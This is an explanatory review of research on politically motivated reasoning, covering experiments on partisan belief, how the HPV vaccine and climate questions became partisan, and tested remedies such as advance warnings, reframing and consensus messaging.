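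Experiments outside politics provide some evidence that group loyalty affects belief. People who are randomly assigned to argue for one side of a case soon shift their own beliefs toward that side. Because the sides are assigned at random, differences in prior beliefs and trust can't explain the shift, but people may have been convinced by the arguments they prepared after spending more time on that side. If partisans also spend more time on their own side's arguments, though, their loyalty is still part of the cause.

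Williams also argues that partisans' errors tend to make their party look good, even when the mistaken beliefs are unpleasant, such as exaggerated dangers that the party promises to fight. When partisans have to accept an awkward fact, they often interpret it to suit their side. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree roughly on how many American soldiers had died, but they disagreed about whether the number was high. They also agreed that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction but disagreed about why. Differences in information cannot easily explain disagreement about how to interpret facts that both sides accept, although the two sides could still have had different expectations about how many soldiers would die.

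A defender of the rival account can reply that partisans believe flattering things about their party because their news sources report them. Williams asks why anyone who wanted the truth would rely on such obviously slanted sources. But the slant may be obvious only to people on the other side. In the earlier calculation, each reader sensibly put more trust in a professor who agreed with her, and the same reasoning applies to newspapers. Williams makes a stronger case when he notes that people show similar biases about sports and ethnic conflict, and that partisans follow the news less when it is bad for their party, which someone who only wanted to know what was happening would have no reason to do.

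In Kahan's theory, a partisan protects her place among her friends, while in Williams's she promotes her party. This difference affects whether false beliefs serve the people who hold them. If one voter can hardly affect an election, her advocacy does the party little good, and any benefit to her must come from elsewhere, perhaps from allies who appreciate her support. Williams concedes that his theory fits poorly with evidence that partisans avoid opposing views, because someone who defends a party, like a press secretary, needs to know what the other side is saying. He suggests that people who avoid those views may be trying to signal their loyalty rather than argue for their party.

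### Motivation to do the arithmetic

The gun-ban experiment might not have been evidence of motivated reasoning as Kahan defines it, even if it had been easy to repeat. Kahan and colleagues thought that their numerate participants had checked only the answers they disliked. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre point out that a motive would then affect whether people reason, but would not distort their reasoning.

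Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people usually did the arithmetic for the skin cream, where no answer threatened them, so the absence of a threat cannot explain why they skipped it when the gun-ban table seemed to favor their side. Perhaps they feared what they would find, but that would be a reason to avoid evidence, like leaving a letter from the bank unopened.

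This argument partly depends on how motivated reasoning is defined. Hutmacher and colleagues explain that some psychologists think it changes the kind of arguments people construct, while others think it mainly changes how hard people think. Checking only the answers one dislikes fits the second description well. It can also lead to lopsided beliefs, even if every calculation a person does is correct, because they never catch the mistakes in answers they like.

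### Experiments that isolate the motive

Researchers have tried to separate what people want to be true from what they already believe by measuring both. In a 2024 study by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, people said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy. Only some of them knew its results, so the researchers could see how much the results affected the ratings. Both beliefs and preferences contributed to bias in the ratings. Stagnaro and colleagues found that most of the bias in their experiment remained after they accounted for prior beliefs. But people may say a policy works because they support it, or support it because they think it works, so measuring both does not fully separate them.

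Hutmacher and colleagues also point out that researchers often don't know what an unbiased answer would be. For example, nobody can say whether a fair reader should rate a study's methods 4 or 5 out of 7.

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that avoids both problems (*The Fake News Effect*, 2020). Suppose a researcher asks a man to estimate a crime statistic, choosing a figure that he thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. He then receives a message that the true figure is higher than his estimate, and he has to judge whether the message came from a truthful source. Because he considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the message gives him no evidence about the source. If he cares only about accuracy, he should trust either message equally. If he is more inclined to trust the one that suits his politics, his prior belief about crime cannot be the reason. Giving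 that belief too much or too little weight cannot explain the difference either.

Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. His results are better evidence than Kahan's that people's political desires affect their beliefs. But they depend on people thinking the true answer is as likely to be above their estimate as below it. They also don't show where the desires come from. A Republican might want crime to have risen under a Democratic president because his friends would expect him to say so, because he wants his party to win, or because he enjoys being right about Democrats.

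Other researchers have tried to create a political motive directly. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres report two experiments about climate change. They asked some participants to view arguments "through a political lens" and told them they would later have to explain their party affiliation. All participants then rated how far they agreed with six arguments. The researchers compared ratings of arguments that suited a participant's party with ratings of those that did not.

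In the first experiment, with 808 people, the instruction had no clear overall effect on this gap. In the second, with 911, it widened the gap among people who did badly on puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. For someone who solved none of them, the gap grew by an estimated 9 points or so on a 100-point scale. People who solved most of the puzzles were, if anything, less polarized with the instruction. If group loyalty makes good reasoners more biased, as Kahan proposed, a reminder of their loyalties should have made them more polarized.

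It isn't clear, though, that this instruction gave anyone a new motive. Some participants may have taken it as a request to answer as a typical partisan would, and others as a warning to watch for political spin. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, a summary of a 2024 conference paper, the political scientist Vittorio Merola argues that an experiment can settle the question only if it changes people's motives, and that nobody had yet done this cleanly.

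### Where do the beliefs and the trust come from?

Even if people judge new evidence fairly in light of their existing beliefs, group loyalty could still be responsible for those beliefs. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has defended Kahan's kind of experiment by arguing that partisans bring different beliefs to the laboratory because of earlier motivated reasoning.

A small bias can add up over the years. Suppose two people start with even odds on a claim and see five studies for it and five against, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in its own direction. A fair reader would still be at 50%. But if one of them finds the studies against the claim unwelcome and treats each as if its ratio were only 2, she will end up 88% sure of the claim. If the other discounts the studies for the claim in the same way, he will end up at 12%. If both then judged an eleventh study fairly, an experimenter who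 tested them on it would find no bias.

Innocent causes can produce the same result. Someone whose newspaper reported all five favorable studies and only two of the others would be 96% sure without misjudging anything. Williams rejects Stanovich's defense because experiments on how people judge new evidence don't show where their old beliefs came from.

Trust in sources raises the same question. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, the political scientist Andrew Little models a person who wants to reach one conclusion and has to keep her other beliefs consistent with it. If she wants to think well of a politician and a newspaper reports that he took bribes, she can keep her good opinion of him by deciding that the newspaper is biased. She may later dismiss its other stories because she sincerely believes it is unreliable. An experimenter who measured her trust in the newspaper before showing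 her one of those stories would attribute her reaction to distrust, without seeing that the distrust came from her loyalty to the politician.

To find out whether a person's trust comes from loyalty, researchers would have to look at how that trust changes. Trust that serves accuracy should depend on a source's record. If the homeowner learned that a scientist from the other side had correctly predicted the last ten floods in her county, she should trust him more on sea levels, even if his conclusions displeased her friends. If her trust depended on which side he was on, his record would matter much less.

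Party positions could provide another test. Partisans sometimes revise their beliefs quickly when their party changes its position. Both accounts can explain this, because partisans may follow the party out of loyalty or because they trust its judgment. Researchers could remove the second reason by telling people that the party's leaders knew nothing about the subject and chose their position by tossing a coin. If people still followed the party, and did so more when their friends would see their answers, loyalty to the group would be the likelier explanation.

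## How does a factual question become a sign of political loyalty, and can that be prevented?

Partisans may disagree about a fact because they want to keep their friends, or because they began with different beliefs and trust different sources. Neither reason explains how the fact became a partisan issue, when most facts never do. Kahan, in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, argues that explaining why global warming divides Americans by politics requires also asking why pasteurized milk and power lines do not.

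### How few questions divide the public

In spring 2014, Kahan asked 1,800 American adults how much risk they saw in nine things and compared their answers with their politics. More conservative people tended to see much less risk in global warming (a correlation of -0.65), private gun ownership (-0.55) and fracking (-0.50). Politics had little or no relationship with perceived risk for the other six, which were power lines, cell phones, food colorings, artificial sweeteners, genetically modified food and nanotechnology (correlations between -0.11 and 0.11).

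Kahan tests popular explanations of political conflict over factual questions by looking at questions that don't cause such conflict. If ignorance were the cause, people should also be fighting over medical X-rays, since about half of Americans don't know that electrons are smaller than atoms. If the cause were scientists' poor explanations, biologists must have explained pasteurization better than climate scientists explained the greenhouse effect. Kahan finds that hard to believe, though he concedes that nobody has measured it.

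Misinformation is a more plausible cause, but misinformation campaigns don't always succeed. Campaigners spent $25 million on ballot measures to label genetically modified food in Oregon, Washington and California, and lost all three. Fewer than half of Americans knew that such food was on sale, although about three quarters of supermarket products contained it. Similar campaigns in Europe produced widespread anxiety and kept the products off the market. The American defeats are weaker evidence than Kahan suggests, because the Oregon measure lost only narrowly. The campaigners may have persuaded many people without dividing them by party.

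In Kahan's view, people agree about most science because they follow others they trust. Someone who sees her best friend and her brother-in-law eat corn chips without worrying doesn't need a report on genetically modified corn. People spend most of their time with others who share their values, but every large group includes members who understand science and pass on what they know. Kahan adds that a group that regularly misled its members would not last long. That is plausible for beliefs about antibiotics, but much less plausible for the beliefs that divide the parties, because those do the individual no harm when they are false.

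How rarely the parties disagree about facts also depends on which facts one counts. Neither party has proposed removing power lines, so politicians have had little reason to take sides on whether the lines are safe. Some of the agreement Kahan found may last only until someone proposes an expensive policy on the issue.

### What gives a question social meaning

The risk itself does not seem to determine whether people fight about it. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* that genetically modified food bitterly divides the French, who take pride in their nuclear power. Americans feared nuclear power enough to cripple the industry in the 1980s, but they eat genetically modified food without noticing.

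Party leaders can give a factual question its political meaning. *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* observes that psychologists study why people reject claims that clash with their identities, but take for granted which claims do. Explaining why those particular claims clash requires studying parties, ideologies and interest groups. In a 2013 experiment by Druckman and other political scientists, Americans considered arguments about oil drilling and about a bill to help immigrants who had arrived as children. They moved toward their own party's position only when the researchers presented the parties as polarized, according to a summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026). The experiment was about support for policies, and beliefs about facts may be harder to change.

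How a policy is adopted also affects whether people link it to a party. A health board can add a vaccine to a list without making the news, but a bill needs sponsors and votes, so anyone following it learns which party supports it.

Finally, people can argue about a risk in ways that insult another group's way of life. Kahan and Jamieson's team call such arguments "culturally antagonistic memes". During the dispute over the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a liberal commentator told girls that conservatives valued their virginity more than their lives, and a conservative commentator accused the vaccine's supporters of using teenage girls as lab rats. After enough of these insults, a parent who changes her mind about the vaccine may seem to be agreeing with people who despise her.

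### Two vaccines

*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) compares the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended both vaccines for adolescents, although doctors now give the hepatitis B vaccine to infants. The table summarizes the paper's account of what happened next.

| | Hepatitis B vaccine | HPV vaccine |
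|---|---|---|
| Cancer it helps prevent | Liver | Cervical |
| Who could get it at first | Boys and girls | Girls and women |
| Who considered requiring it for school | State health boards | State legislatures |
| Where parents probably first heard of it | Their pediatrician | Political news |
| Result | Most states required it, with little controversy | Bills failed in all but one of the dozens of states that considered them |

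Merck, which made the HPV vaccine Gardasil, did a good deal to cause the difference. It asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for fast-track review, which is for serious conditions. HPV was known to cause such a condition only in women, so in 2006 the FDA approved the vaccine only for women and girls. Magazines soon ran headlines such as "The Slut Shot". Merck also paid Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, to lobby state legislatures to require the vaccine.

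In Texas, Merck agreed to make large campaign contributions to Governor Rick Perry, a Republican whom religious conservatives admired. Perry required the vaccine for schoolgirls, but the legislature overturned his order before anyone had received a shot. Reporters discovered the contributions and then the lobbying, and Merck ended its campaign in February 2007. The episode is a reason not to overestimate party leaders' influence on what their supporters think. Perry was as well placed as anyone to make the vaccine acceptable to the religious right, and he failed, although the contributions probably made it harder for him.

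Merck may have hurried because GlaxoSmithKline was about to sell a competing vaccine. Kahan and Landrum think a slower company would have had approval for both sexes within about three years. State boards would then have considered the vaccine in the usual way, and most parents would have heard about it from a doctor they had chosen.

An experiment from the time gives this account some support. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues asked 1,538 American adults about the vaccine's risks and benefits. Of these, 254 read no arguments, 252 read arguments for and against requiring the vaccine, and 1,032 read similar arguments from invented experts who seemed to hold particular values. People who favored traditional social roles and individual choice saw more risk than those who favored equality and collective responsibility, and reading both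 sides' arguments pushed the groups further apart. The gap grew when each expert took the position people expected from someone with those values. It disappeared when people saw an expert who shared their values argue for the side they were inclined to reject.

### What two cases can show

Americans had already accepted one vaccine for adolescents against a sexually transmitted virus, so they were not bound to fight over every such vaccine.

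Comparing the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines cannot show which of their differences mattered. The girls-only approval, the lobbying, the bills and the headlines happened together, and any one of them might have been enough to politicize the HPV vaccine. According to Kahan and Landrum, every other childhood vaccine that states require took the administrative route, so HPV is the only one that went through legislatures. American politics and media also changed a good deal between 1992, when the American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed hepatitis B vaccination for all children, and 2006, when the HPV vaccine was approved. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to baby as well as through sex, so parents could think about that vaccine without thinking about their children having sex.

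Vaccination rates are poor evidence here too. More than 90% of young teenagers had received the hepatitis B vaccine while legislators were fighting about the HPV vaccine, but partly because many of them needed it to attend school.

Kahan and Landrum also report that groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine's approval as long as no state required it by law. This supports their view that the campaign for mandates caused the dispute. But some of those groups may have objected to compulsion from any source, so a health board's mandate would have angered them too. Rhode Island did require the vaccine through the administrative route in 2015, but one small state acting eight years after the worst of the dispute provides little evidence.

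### The Zika experiment

An experiment can change the arguments people hear while holding everything else constant. Kahan, Jamieson and two other researchers ran such an experiment in April and May 2016 about Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Americans had heard of Zika but did not yet disagree about it along political lines.

The researchers gave each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories, all with the same facts about Zika and the same official advice for couples. One story covered only public health. Another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that illegal immigrants could spread it. Participants then said how dangerous they thought Zika was and how worried they were that it would reach them.

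The table shows average concern in the two groups that the researchers expected to differ most. Scores are in standard deviations, and 0 is close to the average for everyone.

| Group | Health story | Global warming story | Immigration story |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who favor traditional hierarchy and individual choice | -0.20 | -0.49 | 0.16 |
| People who favor equality and collective responsibility | 0.25 | 0.25 | -0.06 |

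The global warming story widened the gap from 0.45 to about 0.75, entirely because the first group became less worried. Using Zika to raise alarm about the climate would therefore have reassured skeptics without making anyone more worried. The immigration story reversed the gap.

The charged stories also seem to have interfered with learning. People who read either story scored 0.12 standard deviations lower (± 0.08) on a test of facts about Zika. Among people with fairly high science comprehension, those whose side had reason to be alarmed were 21 percentage points more likely to believe that infected people always notice symptoms soon. That belief sounds alarming, but it could falsely reassure an infected man who feels well, and he could then infect a pregnant partner. People with average science comprehension showed almost no such effect. The researchers considered this difference their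 most compelling evidence, but it only just reached statistical significance. Larger studies of numeracy have also mostly not found that skill amplifies bias, so the result needs to be replicated.

The stories also had no effect on support for policies to fight Zika, perhaps because nearly everyone already supported them. When the researchers sorted people by party and ideology, the immigration story still moved the two sides in opposite directions, but the global warming story had no clear effect on the gap between them. So the evidence that a story can create a division between parties, rather than between cultural outlooks, comes only from the immigration story.

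Prior beliefs and trust, rather than group loyalty, could explain part of the result, as in Kahan's earlier experiments. For example, a person who doubts global warming may discount the rest of a story that opens with a warning from environmentalists. The distinction may not matter much to public health officials, because linking a disease to a political dispute divides people either way.

### Preventing the division

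*Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* argues that correct information is not enough and that someone also has to keep factual questions from becoming signs of political loyalty. Kahan and his coauthors have proposed several ways to do this.

One way to prevent this is to forecast which technologies are vulnerable by testing them, as the Zika researchers did. The HPV experiment came too late to forecast the danger. Its participants answered in April and August 2007, after Merck had stopped lobbying and after a year of headlines about promiscuity, so Kahan and Landrum are generous in saying that it took place while there was still time to change course. The danger was foreseeable, since other commentators had warned of trouble in 2006.

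Forecasts will also produce many false alarms, because so few questions become divisive. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new technologies would eventually divide the parties, and that a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 107 technologies, and only 8 of those warnings (about 7%) will be right. Nanotechnology may be a false alarm of this kind. In 2009, Kahan and several colleagues reported that balanced information about it divided people in an experiment, but five years later his survey found almost no political difference. Cheaper tests that replace people with language models may not solve this. Pate and colleagues asked ten models to stand in for participants in four earlier experiments on political reasoning, and none matched the human results well. Most were small models, though, and newer ones might do better.

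False alarms do little harm if the precaution has few drawbacks. Often it will, since keeping a vaccine on the usual administrative route mostly means leaving legislators out of it. Giving up fast-track approval has a larger drawback because it delays vaccination for some girls. Suppose 2 million girls reach the recommended age each year, and fast-track approval lets 20% of them get a vaccine three years sooner. Over those three years, 1.2 million girls benefit. If the resulting controversy lowers vaccination by 10 percentage points, 200,000 fewer girls are vaccinated each year, which cancels the gain after six years. Whether to wait depends on how long the controversy would last, which nobody can know in advance.

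The administrative route also has a political drawback. Kahan and Landrum favor it because interest groups have little chance to influence health boards, but voters have little chance to influence them either. Whether a state should make parents vaccinate their daughters is partly a question about values, and some people will reasonably want elected representatives to answer it.

Kahan's more ambitious proposal is to make some institution responsible for how science reaches the public. The FDA has no duty to consider how a fast-track decision will affect public understanding, and no agency oversees how companies campaign for school vaccine requirements. Medical Xpress' *Neglect of 'science communication environment' puts vaccine acceptance at risk* (2013), a summary of an article by Kahan, describes this neglect as a bigger threat to childhood vaccination than ignorance, distrust or misinformation.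 An agency with this job could test a plan for introducing a vaccine in advance and get information to doctors and community groups before the arguments started, though it could not stop anyone from making inflammatory ones. Kahan and Jamieson's team admit that this advice is general, and have not tested it.

### Warning people in advance

There is better evidence on a narrower measure, warning people that someone is about to politicize the science. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen, 2018) reports an experiment that Bolsen and Druckman published in 2015. They define politicization as emphasizing the uncertainty in all science to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. In a survey of 2,484 Americans, some read about fracking and others about carbon nanotubes, tiny structures with possible uses in energy. The table shows average support for using each technology, on a scale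 from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Favorable scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicized information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| A warning, then politicized information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicized information, then a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same, with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

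Politicizing the science reduced support for fracking by 3.91 points compared with the favorable information. A warning beforehand prevented about 90% of that loss, while a correction afterward reversed a little over 40%. The figures for nanotubes were about 80% and 40%. Encouraging people to be accurate made the correction work better.

These effects are very large. The gap between favorable and politicized information about fracking was roughly four standard deviations, while the largest shift in the Zika experiment was 0.65. People probably answered largely from what they had just read, and outside a survey they would have other sources and time to forget the warning. The fracking experiment also measured support for a technology, which can depend on values as well as on the science. Average support can also rise without the parties moving closer together.

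The warnings failed on climate change. Bolsen and Druckman found that a statement of the scientific consensus persuaded everyone except knowledgeable Republicans. But when they also told some people that the science was too politicized to trust, the statement no longer increased belief in human-caused warming among less knowledgeable people in either party, and neither a warning nor a correction restored its effect. The timing of the warnings can't fully explain this failure. They came after people had taken sides on climate change, but Americans were also sharply divided over fracking by 2014, and warnings worked there.

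### Childhood vaccines

Childhood vaccination is now a test of these ideas. Some years ago, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, warned that the conditions that had damaged the HPV vaccine's public reception could spread to childhood vaccines in general. The group worried mainly about journalists and advocates, who it thought were exaggerating public opposition and might turn vaccination into a contest between groups.

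The federal government has since become a source of the dispute. Until November 2025, the CDC said that vaccines had no link to autism, in line with the broad scientific consensus. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* reports that on November 19 the agency changed its website to say that this claim was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. No study can completely rule out a small effect, so the new wording is a fair example of what Bolsen and Druckman mean by politicization, and it came from the agency that would normally issue the warning.

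This is a problem for Kahan's proposals, which rely on health agencies to stay out of politics. Many states base their school vaccine requirements on expert recommendations so that legislators don't have to vote on each vaccine. Kahan and Landrum quote a typical law, from Connecticut, which required the state's health commissioner to follow the schedules of a CDC committee and two medical societies. The arrangement works quietly as long as all three agree. If the CDC departs from the medical societies, the commissioner has to choose between them, and either choice will look political.

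### Who would do the preventing?

Politicians can use a dispute over a vaccine to raise money and to show voters whose side they are on, so they may not want to create an agency to prevent such disputes or leave an existing one alone. Advocacy groups have similar incentives. The groups that tied Zika to immigration or climate change wanted attention for their causes, and any harm to public understanding fell mostly on other people, as in the commons problem that Kahan describes.

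The Cultural Cognition Project partly anticipates this objection. It attributes the HPV vaccine dispute to the lack of any institution to protect public understanding, rather than to Merck's recklessness or opportunistic activists. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why legislators who benefit from such disputes would create one.

State legislatures gave health boards the power to choose required vaccines long before the HPV vaccine, and for decades they mostly left the boards alone. Legislators may be glad to hand over decisions that are dull, technical and likely to bring complaints. This suggests that it is easiest to keep a question from becoming a sign of loyalty before it has any political value, though few people will bother to do so while nobody is fighting about it.

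Some preventive steps don't need politicians. Merck could have waited for ordinary approval or hired different lobbyists, and medical societies can test their own messages and publish their own vaccine schedules. A company racing a competitor will still be tempted by the faster route, but Merck gained very little from it. Its campaign won a school requirement in only one state, Virginia, where the company had also agreed to open a factory.

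## What helps once a question has become a sign of loyalty?

Preventive measures come too late for climate change and gun control, because the homeowner already knows which answer her friends expect. Someone who wants her to accept the evidence can still try to change how accepting it would affect her socially, what she knows, or what she gains from being right. In the earlier example, she expected to lose $50 by disagreeing with her friends about trade and a tenth of a cent by voting on a mistaken belief. Some remedies try to reduce the first loss, and others try to increase the second. Information changes neither loss, so it should help little if she is protecting her place among her friends, though it should help a good deal if she only lacks facts.

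### Flood planning in southeast Florida

Kahan's main proposal for reducing the social penalty is disentanglement, which means asking about or presenting a fact so that accepting it does not signal loyalty to a group. His reworded evolution question did this in a survey. The Cultural Cognition Project's *What SE Florida can teach us about the political science of climate* gives a political example from four counties whose residents disagree about global warming but support preparing for rising seas.

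Broward, Miami-Dade, Monroe and Palm Beach counties formed a regional climate compact in 2009. The area elects similar numbers of Republicans and Democrats, yet all four counties ratified a joint plan with 110 action items, and officials did not divide by party during the approval process. Many of the items protect the region from the sea, such as barriers around hospitals and power plants. Others reduce emissions through public transportation and energy-efficiency standards.

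In Kahan's view, people who take a position in the national debate are showing whose side they are on, while the compact asked residents what they knew about living in a place that floods. Local planners had used scientific models to keep salt out of the drinking water since the 1960s, so using science this way was nothing new. Kahan adds in *Making Climate-Science Communication Evidence-based* that people of any party take part in such planning as property owners, taxpayers and insurance policyholders. They also hear the science from neighbors and local utility companies instead of national politicians.

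Officials defended this arrangement when someone brought up the national dispute. At a public meeting in 2013, the moderator, a radio host who had just moved from Chicago, asked what Republicans in Washington had against science. Kristin Jacobs, the Democratic mayor of Broward County, replied that three of the four mayors involved were Republicans, and that a group representing 100 of the county's largest businesses was helping sponsor the event.

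The case shows that people who disagree about global warming can agree on a plan that relies on climate science. It does not show how often this works, because Kahan chose a success to explain. He also compares two other states, Virginia and North Carolina. He says supporters of flood planning kept it separate from global climate change in Virginia but failed to do so in North Carolina, and he blames that failure for the North Carolina legislature's decision to restrict state planners to historical data on sea levels. But the two states differ in other ways, and he argues that such ideas are only plausible guesses until someone tests them in field experiments.

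Southeast Floridians also had a personal reason to be right, since a resident who ignores the risk of flooding may lose her house. Accuracy therefore brought them little social penalty and a large reward, and we can't tell from this case which one mattered. The planning also didn't settle the national question, which still divided residents, especially those who understood science best.

In 2022 the compact called for net-zero emissions by 2050, according to the Miami Herald's *DeSantis signs into law the anti-DEI bill decried by Miami officials*. But in April 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that forbids local governments to adopt net-zero policies. The Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) explains that the law also bars them from joining any organization with a policy of limiting greenhouse gas emissions. Inside Climate News' *New Florida Law Bans Local Net-Zero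 Emissions Policies* reports that Leon County responded by withdrawing its climate emergency declaration, although one environmental lawyer thought the law still allowed other efforts to cut emissions.

The compact itself was still meeting in November 2026. Officials there worried that Amendment 3, which Florida voters had just approved, could stall flood control work (Staletovich, 2026: *Voters face 'rude awakening' in wake of Amendment 3 passage*). So agreement on flooding did not protect the part of the plan that most resembled the national dispute.

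### Leaving out the words "climate change"

Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) tested one part of the Florida approach in an experiment reported in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*. They asked 1,516 Republicans about policies for coping with extreme weather, such as stricter building codes. For half of the participants, they added to every question that human-induced climate change was causing the weather. Everyone then answered the same questions about policies to reduce climate change. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

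| Policies | Questions mentioned only extreme weather | Questions added human-induced climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with extreme weather, all participants | 4.59 | 4.23 |
| Coping with extreme weather, strong Republicans | 4.51 | 4.02 |
| Coping with extreme weather, weaker Republicans | 4.75 | 4.67 |
| Reducing climate change, all participants | 4.18 | 4.17 |

Support for coping with the effects of climate change rose when the phrase "climate change" was left out, apparently because strong Republicans objected to it. This is consistent with the phrase signaling loyalty to the other side, but the researchers had not registered their prediction about strong Republicans in advance, and part of the pattern could be due to chance. Prior beliefs could also explain the objection. Someone who thinks the weather is changing naturally may oppose a policy to cope with "human-induced" storms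 because she rejects the premise.

The shorter wording did not make anyone more willing to reduce emissions. Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that talking about storms without mentioning their cause could undermine efforts to cut emissions, though it didn't in their experiment. They measured opinions only once, so they can't tell whether the extra support would last if a campaign restored the omitted words.

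### Evidence paired with a welcome policy

Kahan's geoengineering experiment tried to make climate evidence easier for skeptics to accept by pairing it with a remedy they might like.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, tested this with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Each person first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights. Everyone then evaluated the same invented journal article, which reported that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought.

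People who favor hierarchy and individual choice rated the article 0.17 points higher on a standardized scale after the geoengineering story than after the story about emission limits. People who favor equality and collective responsibility rated it 0.20 points lower. So the two groups disagreed less about the article, but partly because the second group found it less convincing. Kahan and colleagues say the aim is for people to consider evidence with less hostility, not to lead them to a particular conclusion. That is a reasonable aim for a public debate, but the remedy has a drawback, because it works partly by making people doubt sound evidence.

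The groups also disagreed about as much after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that calls for emission limits can widen the gap than that geoengineering can close it. The researchers point out that people outside an experiment usually hear about climate science alongside a proposed policy, so the useful comparison is between the two policies. The groups' disagreement about how dangerous climate change is did not differ significantly among the three stories.

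The news story also made geoengineering sound better than it is. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, notes that the story expressed no doubt that the technology would work and said it would spare people the heavy cost of regulation. Real proposals for removing carbon from the air are expensive, and reflecting sunlight could require an international body to set the world's temperature, which skeptics of regulation might like even less than a carbon tax. An accurate story might therefore have had no effect.

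Later studies give the idea little support. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that reading about geoengineering did not make American conservatives less skeptical of human-caused climate change, and that some descriptions of it reduced support for cutting emissions. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, used a more balanced description and found no clear effect on support for cutting emissions. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), an experiment with 2,000 American voters, the party of the person providing the information mattered more than how that person described the technology, so a messenger the audience welcomes may help more than a policy it likes.

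### Self-affirmation

Another approach is to try to make people feel secure enough to accept unwelcome facts, without changing the evidence or the policy. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people defend particular beliefs partly to maintain a general sense of their own worth. If so, reminding them of something else they value about themselves should make them less defensive. In a typical self-affirmation exercise, a person chooses a value, such as kindness or creativity, and writes for a few minutes about a time when it mattered to them.

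Early results were promising. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele reported that after an exercise of this kind, people were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment.

Self-affirmation has worked less well in tests on political facts. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler compared it with plain information in *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions* (2019). Graphs of the relevant data reduced false beliefs, but self-affirmation did not consistently make people more willing to accept unwelcome facts. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by separate research teams that used different exercises and measured outcomes ranging from factual beliefs to dislike of the other party. The teams consistently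 found little effect.

These failures count against the idea that people hold on to political beliefs to feel good about themselves. They are less relevant to Kahan's account, in which the homeowner is protecting her standing with other people. Writing about her kindness may raise her opinion of herself, but it doesn't change how her friends would react if she told them that humans are warming the planet.

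### Telling people what scientists agree on

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so communicators have publicized that about 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. The communicators hope that people who learn this will become more likely to accept human-caused warming, and then worry more about it and support action.

Kahan has objected to this strategy for several reasons, one of which comes from his 2011 experiment with the well-credentialed scientists. People who favor equality and collective responsibility were 72 percentage points more likely than people who favor hierarchy and individual responsibility to call a scientist an expert on climate change if he considered it a high risk. When the same scientist considered the evidence inconclusive, the second group was 54 points more likely to call him an expert. Kahan infers that people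 are similarly selective about whom they count as experts outside the laboratory, and so conclude that most scientists agree with their group.

He also thinks the message can insult the people it is supposed to persuade. In the Cultural Cognition Project's account of Florida, he paraphrases it as asking skeptics whether they are stupid. In a 2017 reanalysis of an influential American study, he pointed out that people who saw the message raised their estimates of scientific agreement but did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

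*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest international test, and it bears on all three objections. It used online samples totalling 10,527 people. Telling people about the scientific consensus improved their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but it increased their own belief in climate change and its human causes by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action. A second version of the message, which added that most scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

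An improvement of 0.47 would move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 68th percentile, while an improvement of 0.10 would move her to about the 54th.

The test did not support Kahan's worry that the message provokes resistance. The message worked somewhat better among people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists, probably because they had underestimated the scientists' agreement by more. But, as in Kahan's reanalysis, learning what scientists think did little to change people's own views. The samples were not representative of their countries, but the message is inexpensive and apparently harmless, so even a small effect may be worth having.

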